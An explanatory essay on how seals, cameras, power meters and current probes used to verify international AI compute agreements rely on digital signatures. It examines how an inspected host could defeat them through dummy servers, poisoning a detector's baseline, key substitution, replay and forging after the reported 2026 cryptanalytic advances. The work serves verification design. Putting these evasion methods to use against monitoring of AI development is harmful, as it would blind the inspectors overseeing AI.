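# How physical methods of verifying AI computing depend on digital signatures

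## What are physical checks on AI computing, and where do signatures come in?

Physical checks on AI computing examine the hardware itself to find out how many AI chips a state or company has, where they are and roughly what they are doing. They include seals on server racks, cameras in data centers, meters on power lines, sensors on doors, and visits by inspectors who count chips. Governments would need such checks if they agreed to limit AI development but did not trust one another to comply. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and much of the equipment they propose comes from nuclear inspection.

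The host is the state or company whose data centre is being inspected. It controls the building and its networks, and it may want to cheat. The inspectorate is the body that carries out the checks, and its staff are usually off site. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), in-person inspection can be deployed today, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. This makes it appealing to leave devices on site that send readings back to the inspectorate.

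### What an agreement might limit, and what each device is for

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider two kinds of violation: training runs that break the rules, and data centres of a forbidden size, number, location or type. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose specific limits for both. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of a run's size) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An inspectorate would therefore have to check how many chips there are, what they are doing, and whether any have moved.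 Enforcing export controls also requires checking whether chips have moved, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, discuss many of the same tools for that purpose.

The proposals overlap a good deal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras and four include measuring devices placed outside the chip.

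A seal joins the moving parts of a container, such as a rack door and its frame, so that nobody can get in without opening the seal or breaking the container. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses two types, both defined in its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022). A passive seal carries a unique number and distinctive markings but has no monitoring circuit, so someone has to examine it on site or at headquarters. An active seal has a battery and a circuit that continuously monitors the seal's loop, for instance a fibre-optic cable, and logs every opening and closing. Inspectors can read it on site or, where the arrangement allows, remotely.

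Cameras cover a whole room. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), their main purpose in a data centre is to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes pointing them at the other verification equipment to catch tampering.

Power meters can help check how much work a machine did, because every operation takes energy. The energy drawn sets only a loose upper limit, since the host can vary the energy each operation takes through the number format, the data and the voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden computation that a power trace could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the number format the host declares. On Nvidia A100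 chips the worst case was 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because the host can run the hidden work in a faster format than the declared one. It fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the inspectorate re-run the declared work.

Measuring the current supplied to a single chip gives more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of an Nvidia H200 and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work only. The detector caught all 188 bursts of training interleaved with that work, the shortest about five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip running a small model, so it is unclear how well the method would work across a large cluster.

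### The measurement and the report

In a physical check, only the measurement is physical, such as a fibre breaking, light falling on a lens, or current flowing through a cable. The report of the measurement is data that someone in another country reads on a screen. An inspector standing at the rack can observe the measurement almost directly, but an inspector at headquarters has only the report.

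The host can attack either the measurement or the report, and the defences are different. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left. This is an attack on the measurement, because even a camera with flawless cryptography would have sent authentic footage of the dummies. Avellar and Grunewald also worry about synthetic video feeds, which are an attack on the report.

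Kimpson's probe has a weakness of the first kind. The detector learns what permitted work looks like from recordings made on the host's own chips, so a host that trains a model during the recording can make the detector miss training later. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one hidden run to zero. Signing the recordings would not prevent this, because the recordings would be genuine.

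Both power studies assume that the verifier receives a trustworthy reading. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an off-chip meter does not depend on any chip or software under the host's control, and then assume that the host cannot forge the power trace. Kimpson likewise assumes that the verifier owns the probe and that the trace reaches the verifier. These assumptions are sensible in a study of what current and power can reveal, but a working regime has to make them true, usually through cryptography if the reading travels through the host's premises.

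### One opened rack

Suppose the inspectorate has fitted an active seal to the door of rack 12, and one night, after the inspectors have left, somebody opens the door. The seal in this example follows designs from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that builds monitoring devices for nuclear inspection. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) describes these designs, and *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) sets out the underlying rules.

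1. The door opens and the fibre-optic loop breaks. The host's first opportunity comes before this point. It could take off the back panel and remove the chips with the loop still whole. Only a sound container prevents that, and so the IAEA requires an examination of the container and the means of attachment as well as the seal.
2. The seal's circuit detects the break. The host could try to get inside the housing, either to feed the circuit a false signal or to copy its secret key. Sandia's housing is a tamper-responding enclosure: when it detects an attempt to open it, the device destroys its keys. The seal then reverts to a default key, which the inspectorate can recognise as a sign of tampering.
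3. The seal composes a message, say "rack 12, opened, 02:14, message 4817", and signs it. Sandia's devices sign at the source, inside the housing. If a computer down the corridor did the signing, the host could change the message on its way there.
4. The message crosses the host's network, where the host has its freest hand. It can alter the message, swap it for another, send an old one again, delay it or delete it. Networking equipment that belongs to the inspectorate is only a partial answer, since, as Coram and colleagues observe, it still sits on the host's site and is open to intrusion.
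5. The inspectorate's computer checks the signature and the message number. This happens out of the host's reach, but the host may have done its work earlier. If it managed to substitute the key that the computer uses for checking, its forgeries will pass.

A signature protects against alteration and substitution at step 4, but not against deletion. To make deletion noticeable, the seal has to send routine messages even when nothing has happened, so that a missing message serves as a warning. That warning is ambiguous, since the host can blame a power cut.

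When a message arrives, the inspectorate has to establish which device sent it, that nobody has altered it, and that it is fresh, meaning that the device has just taken the reading and the host is not resending an old one. The IAEA definition of authentication covers the first two. Freshness needs a separate check, because a genuine message remains genuine when the host records it and replays it. Sandia's devices number their messages in rising order, which exposes repeats and gaps but not delays. To detect delays, the inspectorate can send a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number, and require the device to include it in its next signed reply. Avellar and Grunewald suggest the same method for live video, where the auditor asks staff to hold up a code they have only just received.

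### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint of a message, computed with a public algorithm. Changing one character of the message gives a quite different hash, and nobody should be able to find two messages with the same hash. A hash by itself doesn't show who sent the message, since the host could alter the message and attach a new hash.

A message authentication code (MAC) is computed from a message and a secret key. The device and the inspectorate hold the same key, and the inspectorate repeats the calculation to see whether the codes match. Sandia's first remotely monitored seal used this method. It takes little computation, which matters when a battery has to last for years, and the electronics are simple enough to examine for hidden features. The drawback is that anyone who can check a MAC can also produce one.

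A digital signature uses two keys. The device signs with a private key that it never reveals, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A toy version of RSA, an early scheme that is still common, shows how this can work. In this example, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message "rack 12 opened" has the hash 4. The seal raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The inspectorate cubes 16, which gives 4,096, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the message it received. If the host changes "opened" to "closed", the hash becomes 5, but the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails.

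To pass, the host needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. With numbers this small, it can find one (14) by trial and error. It could also factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out that the private key is 7, because 3 times 7 is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, the product of 3 − 1 and 11 − 1. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, and the scheme's security depends on the belief that factoring such a number takes more computation than an attacker can manage. A signature scheme is forgeable when a belief of this sort is false and someone without the private key can produce valid signatures with a feasible amount of computation. Sandia's devices use a scheme built on elliptic curves, which depends in the same way on a different hard problem.

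The remaining attack is the key substitution in step 5. Coram and colleagues describe this attack on one of their own earlier designs. A new seal sends its public key over the host's network, and the host intercepts it and passes on its own key instead. From then on, the host can sign whatever it likes. Encryption made the swap harder in practice, but it relied on a shared key that an adversary might steal.

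A certificate closes the gap by having someone the checker already trusts sign a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. Sandia uses a simplified version in which the inspectorate runs its own signing authority. The authority signs each seal's public key over a secure channel, for example at headquarters before the seal goes into service. The host then can't swap the key without also forging the authority's signature. But because the certificate itself relies on a signature, a host that can forge the authority's signatures can certify its own keys without breaking any individual seal.

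### Why a signature suits parties that distrust each other

A host has good reason to want to check the messages that leave its building, especially under joint use, where both sides rely on the same instrument. To check a MAC, the host would need the secret key, which would also let it forge readings. If the instrument signs its messages instead, the inspectorate can give the host the public key with little risk, because that key can only verify signatures.

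The arrangement also protects the host. In Sandia's later designs, the seal generates its own key pair and keeps the private key inside the housing, so the inspectorate cannot forge a report of an opening that never happened. The host must still trust that a seal supplied by the inspectorate works this way. If the two sides disagree about a message, a third party can check it with the same public key. A MAC would not show which side wrote the message, because both hold the secret key.

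### What a later visit can still find

Seals and cameras are meant to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item or a room has not changed since inspectors last verified it. Once inspectors have counted the chips in a hall, they do not need to count them again while the record remains unbroken. In nuclear inspections, according to the IAEA, an anomaly in a seal or camera record does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed anything, and inspectors resolve it by verifying the material again.

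That remedy works for lasting evidence, a physical trace that a later visit can still find, such as a cut seal or a missing chip. It does not work for transient activity, which leaves no trace unless someone recorded it at the time. A five-second burst of training ends before anyone could reach the site, and the chip looks the same afterwards. The trained model may survive, but the host can move it elsewhere. An inspectorate that stops trusting last month's seal messages can recount the chips, but it cannot repeat last month's measurements of electrical current if it stops trusting those.

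The IAEA holds that once a security-critical component is compromised, the agency cannot authenticate the information that the equipment produces or use it as an independent basis for conclusions. Forgeable signatures would raise the same problem for a whole class of devices at once, even though their sensors would still measure correctly. Recent findings in cryptography make it worth examining, for each device, how useful its readings would be if signatures were forgeable.

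## What could make today's signatures forgeable?

The host needs the private key of the seal on rack 12 to sign a false report in that seal's name. It can extract the key from the hardware or compute it from the public key. Cryptographers usually mean the second method when they say that someone has broken a signature scheme.

In the toy RSA scheme, a host that has factored 33 knows the private key and can sign "rack 12 closed" exactly as the seal would. It can do the calculation on a computer in another city without touching the seal, so the seal's tamper-responding enclosure detects nothing and does not erase its keys. The seal keeps signing true messages, which the host deletes on its own network and replaces with false ones. With the key, the host can also number its messages correctly and answer the inspectorate's challenges, so the freshness checks fail too. Hiding the public key would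 help little, because the host already holds it under joint use, and with ECDSA, a very common elliptic-curve scheme, anyone can narrow the public key down to a few candidates from a single signed message.

### Breaking a key or extracting it

The host will presumably either extract the private key or break the signature scheme, whichever costs less. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, compares these costs for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the chips that store keys in many computers. Extracting a private key from a TPM probably costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256, a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve, costs more than that, an attacker who wants the key will attack the chip. Garrett did not know what breaking P-256 costs, so could not complete the comparison.

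For a seal, the case for computation over extraction is even stronger. A failed extraction from one of Sandia's seals destroys the keys and alerts the inspectorate, while a computation leaves no trace, so a host might pay well over the price of an extraction to avoid that risk. The host would also have to extract the keys from each seal separately. If that costs $30,000 a seal and a site has 300 seals, the host would spend $9 million and risk discovery 300 times.

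The key of the inspectorate's signing authority is a better target. The host can't physically tamper with it because it is kept at headquarters, but the host can try to compute it from the public key. Success would let the host certify false keys for every seal at every site, which would be well worth a cost of $9 million. A state can afford that but most criminals can't, so a host may be able to forge signatures well before the same scheme becomes unsafe for online shopping.

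### What a quantum computer would do

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers quickly. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating cycle. Take 33 again, and divide the successive powers of 5 by it. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the same ten come round again. Halfway through the cycle, at the fifth power, the remainder is 23. Its neighbours 22 and 24 multiply to 528, which is 16 times 33, so between them they contain both factors of 33: the 11 is in 22 and the 3 is in 24. (Some starting numbers give nothing useful, in which case one tries another.)

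This doesn't help on an ordinary computer, because for a real key the length of the cycle is a number with hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can work on a combination of vastly many powers at once and make them interfere, so that a measurement reveals the length of the cycle. The arithmetic that remains is easy.

Elliptic-curve signatures have the same weakness. The private key is a number, and the public key is the point that results from adding a fixed point on the curve to itself that many times. Working back from the point to the number is hard, but Shor's algorithm does it, again by finding a cycle.

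The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break today's signatures has fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney, a researcher at Google, lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week, assuming that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Elliptic curves take a smaller machine to break, and in March 2026 a team at Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. Nobody is known to have built such a machine. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Vought (2026) writes that one may arrive in the coming decade.

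### The discoveries disclosed in December 2026

Better mathematics could also let ordinary computers forge signatures, and AI seems to have helped develop some. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency did so because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

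Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Two days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the US standards agency.

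Neither the agencies nor the companies have said which algorithm is weak or what an attack would cost. Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involves quantum computers.

The official reassurances apply less to an inspectorate than to the public. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security", but the host being inspected may be a state, which operates in that domain. The weaknesses have always existed, so another country's researchers may already have found them without telling anyone.

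### Which signatures are affected?

The best public clue is a list in the NSA's advisory. The agency asked operators to record the algorithms in each system and to look particularly for some that it has not approved. Its examples were:

- DSA, an old signature scheme
- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521
- EdDSA, a family of elliptic-curve signatures that includes the popular Ed25519
- outdated groups for Diffie-Hellman, a method of agreeing on a secret key
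- pairing-based cryptography, which uses special elliptic curves

The agency accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a base for the root keys at the top of a certificate system, and 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment requires it.

Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptography libraries of the programming language Go, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. The advisory covers Ed25519 and also P-256, since it exempts only larger curves. Pairing-based schemes also mostly work at around 256 bits. The advisory does not list RSA. Valsorda thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a leap in quantum hardware, which the NSA did not mention. On this reading, the advisory's phrase "immediate and widespread" might mean that the attack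 is barely practical and few organisations can afford it.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. Hurst founded Google Trust Services, which issues certificates for websites. The NSA had already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits in earlier guidance, so Hurst would expect those choices with or without a new attack.

That doesn't explain why the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old equipment but not P-256, which Garrett finds odd. By NIST's ratings, P-256 and 3,072-bit RSA are about equally strong, each taking roughly 2^128 operations to break. A 2,048-bit RSA key is weaker than either and falls short of the NSA's own guidance. Perhaps the NSA knows of no equipment that can handle P-256 but not P-384. Otherwise, P-256 may now be weaker than 2,048-bit RSA.

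Google's conduct favours the second explanation. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 but will still trust their P-384 and RSA keys. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that this affects about 23% of all unexpired certificates on the web. Google's own certificate business issued roughly two-thirds of those, so most of the work falls on Google, at a time of year when many operations teams avoid changes. Moving from P-256 to P-384 would also be a strange defence against quantum computers, because the consensus was that a quantum computer able to break one curve would break the other at about the same time. Hurst now writes that Chrome's rule supports Valsorda's account, but stresses that nobody has said what the advance is.

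Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is also moving away from P-256. According to Hurst, Mozilla described a significant advance in classical cryptanalysis, meaning code-breaking on ordinary computers. But Mozilla told Reuters that it had no inside information, so its move adds little independent evidence. In the same Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), the cryptography consultant Nadim Kobeissi said that nothing in the browser makers' plans indicates that they believe a practical break exists today. Chrome will also keep accepting individual websites' P-256 keys. This may mean that forgery is still expensive, although Garrett points out that a stolen website key does far less damage than a stolen authority key.

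The one hint of a wider problem is a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Prince said Cloudflare had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He may know that RSA is affected, or he may only be giving cautious advice to people who need to replace both anyway.

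The companies and two governments have confirmed that some cryptography now in use has weaknesses and that the post-quantum standards do not share them. Chrome's rule is fairly strong evidence that the weaknesses affect 256-bit curves and that ordinary computers can exploit them, but this remains an inference. The cost of a forgery is unknown.

### When must agencies replace their signatures?

Vought's memorandum requires US civilian agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum key exchange (the step in which two computers agree on a secret key) by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures in 2031. They have until 2035 to move the rest. The memorandum carries out the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

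Military and intelligence systems follow other rules. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The Department of War (DoW) strategy requires all DoW systems to use post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2031, unless otherwise noted.

Signatures come late in the civilian timetable because nobody can pass off a forged reading until they can make one, whereas an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. This argument is weaker if an attack already exists, and Valsorda now treats post-quantum signatures as an immediate need. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

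None of these dates would bind an international inspectorate, and its equipment could be hard to change. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Hurst suggests that before signing a contract, buyers ask how a device's algorithm can be changed, because the change may require a new circuit board. He also explains that a computer that still trusts an old signing authority will accept forgeries made in that authority's name, even if it trusts a new one too. An inspectorate would therefore have to reject the old authority altogether, along with every seal it had not yet recertified.

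### Three cases

How much a physical check weakens depends on which signatures the host can forge. There are three cases to consider, each of which includes the one before. In all three, the host has the resources to carry out the attack.

| Case | Signatures the host can forge | Signatures that still hold | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Elliptic curves of 256 bits or fewer, such as P-256 and Ed25519 | RSA, larger curves such as P-384, and post-quantum schemes | An advance in classical cryptanalysis, which may already have happened |
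| B | All RSA and elliptic-curve signatures | Post-quantum schemes such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | A large quantum computer, or a broader classical advance |
| C | Everything in case B, plus lattice signatures such as ML-DSA | Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA | Case B together with a practical attack on lattices, which nobody has published |

An inspectorate planning in December 2026 would be prudent to assume that case A holds for a wealthy state. Sandia's elliptic-curve seals would fail in case A if their curve has 256 bits or fewer, and in case B regardless of the curve's size.

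Hashes and MACs remain secure in all three cases. Shor's algorithm uses the orderly mathematical relation between a public key and its private key, and a MAC has no public key for the host to start from. A hash function scrambles its input through many rounds of simple operations, and cryptographers know of no repeating pattern in the result that a quantum computer could use.

A quantum computer could still speed up plain guessing. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would find one secret key among 2^256 in about 2^128 steps. That is still far too many to carry out, so long keys and long hashes are a sufficient defence. Stern (2026), a presentation on the NSA's quantum-resistant suite, lists the hashes SHA-384 and SHA-512 and the cipher AES-256. Engineers can also build a MAC from these.

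The December discoveries don't appear to change this. The NIST standards that the two companies describe as unaffected include SLH-DSA, which makes its signatures from hashes alone, so a serious flaw in those hashes would have weakened it.

A MAC can still be forged if its key was delivered insecurely. If the seal and the inspectorate agreed on the key over the network using an elliptic-curve exchange, a host that recorded the exchange could work out the key once elliptic-curve cryptography is broken. The host could then produce valid codes even though the MAC algorithm itself was still secure. An inspector can avoid this problem by loading the key by hand.

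### What the lattice papers mean for case C

Lattice signatures depend on the difficulty of finding short steps between points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. ML-DSA uses structured lattices. Their extra regularity makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

On 30 November 2026, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography written by an internal version of its model Claude. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-DSA and ML-KEM, its companion standard for key exchange. The results in the other three support the security of lattice schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to these papers.

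The attack is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who saw the results before publication, estimated that it would take far more than 2^1000 operations even at the standards' lowest security levels. Cryptographers usually consider 2^128 operations infeasible. The panel called the attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that are better in theory but need too much computation to run. It also found no new attack for ordinary computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices. A host would need a powerful quantum computer even to try the attack, and such a machine would already have brought about case B.

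The papers weaken the long-term case for relying on lattices alone. Anthropic said its results lowered its confidence in structured lattices over the long run. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but considers it an open question whether they can do so enough to break the standards. It still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum schemes, at the highest security level their systems support, and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. For equipment that may stay in service for twenty years, as Hurst expects of some devices on sale today, these doubts are a reason to plan for case C before anyone has a practical attack.

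## How does an electronic seal report that it is still closed?

An electronic seal sends the inspectorate a routine message every few hours while its loop is intact, and it sends an extra message immediately if the loop opens. Headquarters can trust these messages only because of the code or signature attached to them, so their trustworthiness depends heavily on how the seal and the inspectorate get their keys.

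Two designs available to nuclear inspectors show how an electronic seal can report that it is still closed. Sandia developed the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array, a family of battery-powered seals that report by radio, for the IAEA. The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) is the IAEA's replacement for an electronic seal from the late 1970s. *Secure Sensor Platform (SSP) Authenticated Switch* (Smartt and Peter-Stein, 2011) reports that the IAEA had evaluated the Sealing Array's underlying platform and accepted it for field use.

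### Inside the seal

The loop is an optical fibre that runs from the seal through the door and its frame and back. In the Sealing Array, an LED sends a coded signal round the fibre (Schoeneman, 2010, *The development and application of the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA)*). The code makes it harder for the host to cut the fibre and shine its own light into the end. The EOSS sends a pulse about every 125 milliseconds through a fibre nine thousandths of a millimetre wide. To bypass the loop, the host would have to splice the fibre between two pulses, and according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, there is no known way to do this.

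The Sealing Array's loop can be up to 50 metres long, and the EOSS's can be more than 1,000 metres. A kilometre of fibre could pass through every rack in a large hall, but a break in it would not show which door somebody had opened.

Tamper sensors protect the electronics. In the EOSS, microswitches detect the opening of the housing, and a foil lining contains fine wires that break if someone drills through it. Either event makes the seal delete its keys. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years powers the deletion, so the host can't prevent it by letting the main batteries run down. Designers also have to choose which events trigger deletion, and Schoeneman warns in *Applications of Next Generation Remote Monitoring System Technologies (NGRMS)* that a poor choice could destroy the keys too early or not at all.

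Each message carries a time from the seal's clock and a serial number from its counter. The Sealing Array's clock drifts by up to two minutes a year, according to *Remote Monitoring Seal System* (Schoeneman, 2008). The counter can be trusted only if the housing is secure. On a related seal, a technician can reset the counter with Sandia National Laboratories' *Secure Sensor Platform Software Utilities v.2.0*, but only by plugging a cable into a connector inside the housing. A host that opened the housing to do this would set off the tamper sensors.

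The Sealing Array keeps a copy of every message in memory that survives a loss of power and can hold several years of messages. It then sends the message by radio to a "translator", a box on the site that stores another copy and forwards the message to headquarters. The EOSS can use cables instead, with up to 32 seals on one chain, so a site with 300 seals would need ten chains.

According to Schoeneman, the Sealing Array normally sends two routine messages a day, so headquarters may be relying on a report that is almost 12 hours old. If the host cuts the connection and then opens the rack, the inspectorate may notice nothing until the next routine message fails to arrive. The seal still records the opening, and headquarters can ask for the missing message even years later.

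### Four generations of keys

Coram and colleagues describe four generations of key management for Sandia's seals, starting with the original Sealing Array. Each was meant to reduce the work of handling keys. We can compare them today by asking what else the host would need to forge a report if it could compute a private key from any public key that the seals use.

The first generation of electronic seals uses shared secret keys. Somebody loads two keys into each seal by hand, one for authentication and one for encryption, and separately loads the same two into the computer at headquarters. For 300 seals, the inspectorate has to load, track and protect 600 keys.

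The seal uses no public keys, so being able to break them would not help the host. The host would have to steal both of the seal's secret keys. Taking them from the seal risks setting off its tamper sensors, but copies also exist outside the seal, and the host could bribe someone who handles them or break into the computer that stores them. Coram and colleagues consider this a significant weakness.

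The host could also try to guess a key. The Sealing Array's keys are 128 bits long, and a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would find one in about 2^64 steps. Even at a million steps a second, which is optimistic, the search would take over 500,000 years. Dividing it among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster.

A Generation 2 seal makes its own signatures. It generates a key pair, keeps the private key inside the housing and sends out the public key when it first connects. In this design, a host can substitute its own public key for the seal's. The seal also encrypts its messages, with a secret key that somebody still loads by hand.

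To forge a message, the host would have to steal that encryption key as well as break the signature. It sees only encrypted data, so it can't read the public key from which it would compute the private one. Even if it learned the public key some other way, it would still need the encryption key to produce a message that headquarters would accept.

A host that has stolen the encryption key can forge reports without breaking any cryptography if it substitutes its own public key when the seal first connects. If the host can also break signatures, it can start forging reports at any later time, even if an inspector collected the public key from the seal in person to prevent substitution. Once signatures can be forged, the security of a generation 2 seal depends only on one shared secret.

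Encryption can partly replace signatures because it makes messages hard to forge, but it is not equivalent to a proper message authentication code (MAC). Coram and colleagues say that a modified message will decrypt into something malformed, which the inspectorate can easily detect. Schoeneman thinks encryption alone can both conceal and authenticate data when only one party uses it. Cryptographers tend to be more cautious, because with some methods of encryption an attacker who can guess a message can change parts of it without knowing the key.

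A company running an AI data centre may well demand to read everything that leaves the building, in case a seal is leaking the company's secrets. If the seal encrypts its messages, the inspectorate can let the company read them by giving it the encryption key. The inspectorate could instead decrypt the messages and send copies back, as Schoeneman suggests for joint use, but the company would then see them only after they had left the building.

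In generation 3, the inspectorate's signing authority vouches for each seal's public key. This prevents simple substitution, and staff no longer have to carry public keys to headquarters. The authority can also vouch for the headquarters computer, so that a seal can check who is sending it commands.

A host that breaks the authority's key does not have to break each seal's key. The inspectorate could remove much of this advantage by storing each seal's public key and investigating any change.

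Sandia left expiry dates out of its simplified certificates because it did not consider them useful in this setting. As a result, the authority's old signatures remain acceptable until the inspectorate sets its computers to reject them.

Even if the authority is compromised, a host that wants to forge reports from 300 generation 3 seals still has to steal 300 encryption keys, because each seal has its own hand-loaded key. *Cryptography in Safeguards* (2013), a set of Sandia National Laboratories training slides, therefore slightly overstates the danger for this generation when it warns that the entire cryptographic system fails in that case.

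**Generation 4: encryption keys agreed over the network.** This generation does away with the hand-loaded encryption key. The seal and headquarters agree on one as follows:

1. The seal generates a temporary key pair, signs the temporary public key with its permanent private key, and sends the result to headquarters.
2. The computer at headquarters checks the signature. It then generates half of a new encryption key, encrypts that half with the temporary public key and sends it back.
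3. The seal decrypts it with the temporary private key.
4. The two sides repeat the process in the other direction to exchange the other half, and then discard the temporary keys.

The temporary keys protect old messages. If the host records all the traffic and extracts the seal's permanent private key years later, it still can't decrypt the recordings, because the temporary private keys no longer exist.

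This doesn't help if the host can compute private keys from public ones, which requires no theft or bribery. The temporary public keys crossed its network, so it can compute the temporary private keys from its recording, decrypt both halves and assemble the encryption key. It can also compute the seal's permanent private key and sign whatever it likes.

If each computation takes a lot of resources, the host can instead compute the authority's private key once and use it to certify two false keys. It can then pose as headquarters to the seal and as the seal to headquarters, agreeing on a separate encryption key with each.

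### Did convenience make the seals weaker?

Broadly, each generation made keys easier to manage by relying more on public-key mathematics, so the first is now the safest and the fourth the most exposed. Coram and colleagues present it as a benefit of generation 4 that only the signing authority's key pair needs close protection, but this also means that a forger has to break only one key pair.

In generations 2 and 3, a forger still has to steal a secret from each seal or from the inspectorate. Security drops sharply only with generation 4, which removes that secret.

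Generation 1 is safest only against this particular attack, and it is the worst of the four against a dishonest employee because both keys exist outside the seal. Sandia wasn't simply trading security for convenience. *Next Generation Remote Monitoring Systems Program Development of the Secure Sensor Platform* (Schoeneman, 2009) lists "stronger cryptography and reduced key management loads" as a single item among its future goals. The later generations were probably stronger against the threats the designers had in mind.

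An inspectorate can't tell a seal's generation from its age. Coram and colleagues hoped that all of Sandia's monitoring devices would support generation 4 by the end of 2016. But in *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report*, Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2017) describe a newer seal, without a radio, that is generation 2 and puts its public key in its first message. They sensibly advise inspectors to read that message immediately after setting up the seal, so that they can detect any later change to the key.

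### Which algorithm does the Sealing Array use?

Sandia's documents seem to disagree about which algorithm the sensors use for authentication. Schoeneman writes that they use 128-bit AES, a cipher with a shared secret key, for both authentication and encryption. Hymel's *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (2014) lists 233-bit ECDSA for authentication and 128-bit AES only for encryption.

Schoeneman and Hymel are almost certainly describing different versions of the seal, Schoeneman generation 1 and Hymel generation 2 or later. Schoeneman mentions an add-on processor, then nearly finished, that would let any sensor on the platform make public-key signatures. Hymel's list of the Sealing Array's parts includes a "public key authentication processor". Hymel also co-wrote the paper by Coram and colleagues, which appeared in the same year and describes the original Sealing Array as a shared-key device.

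The terminology is also confusing. Coram and colleagues use "digital signature" even for codes made with a shared key, and Schoeneman writes in a summary of the Sealing Array that it authenticates signals "by private key", meaning a secret key. An inspectorate that wants to know whether its seals are at risk should check which processor each unit contains and how the unit got its keys.

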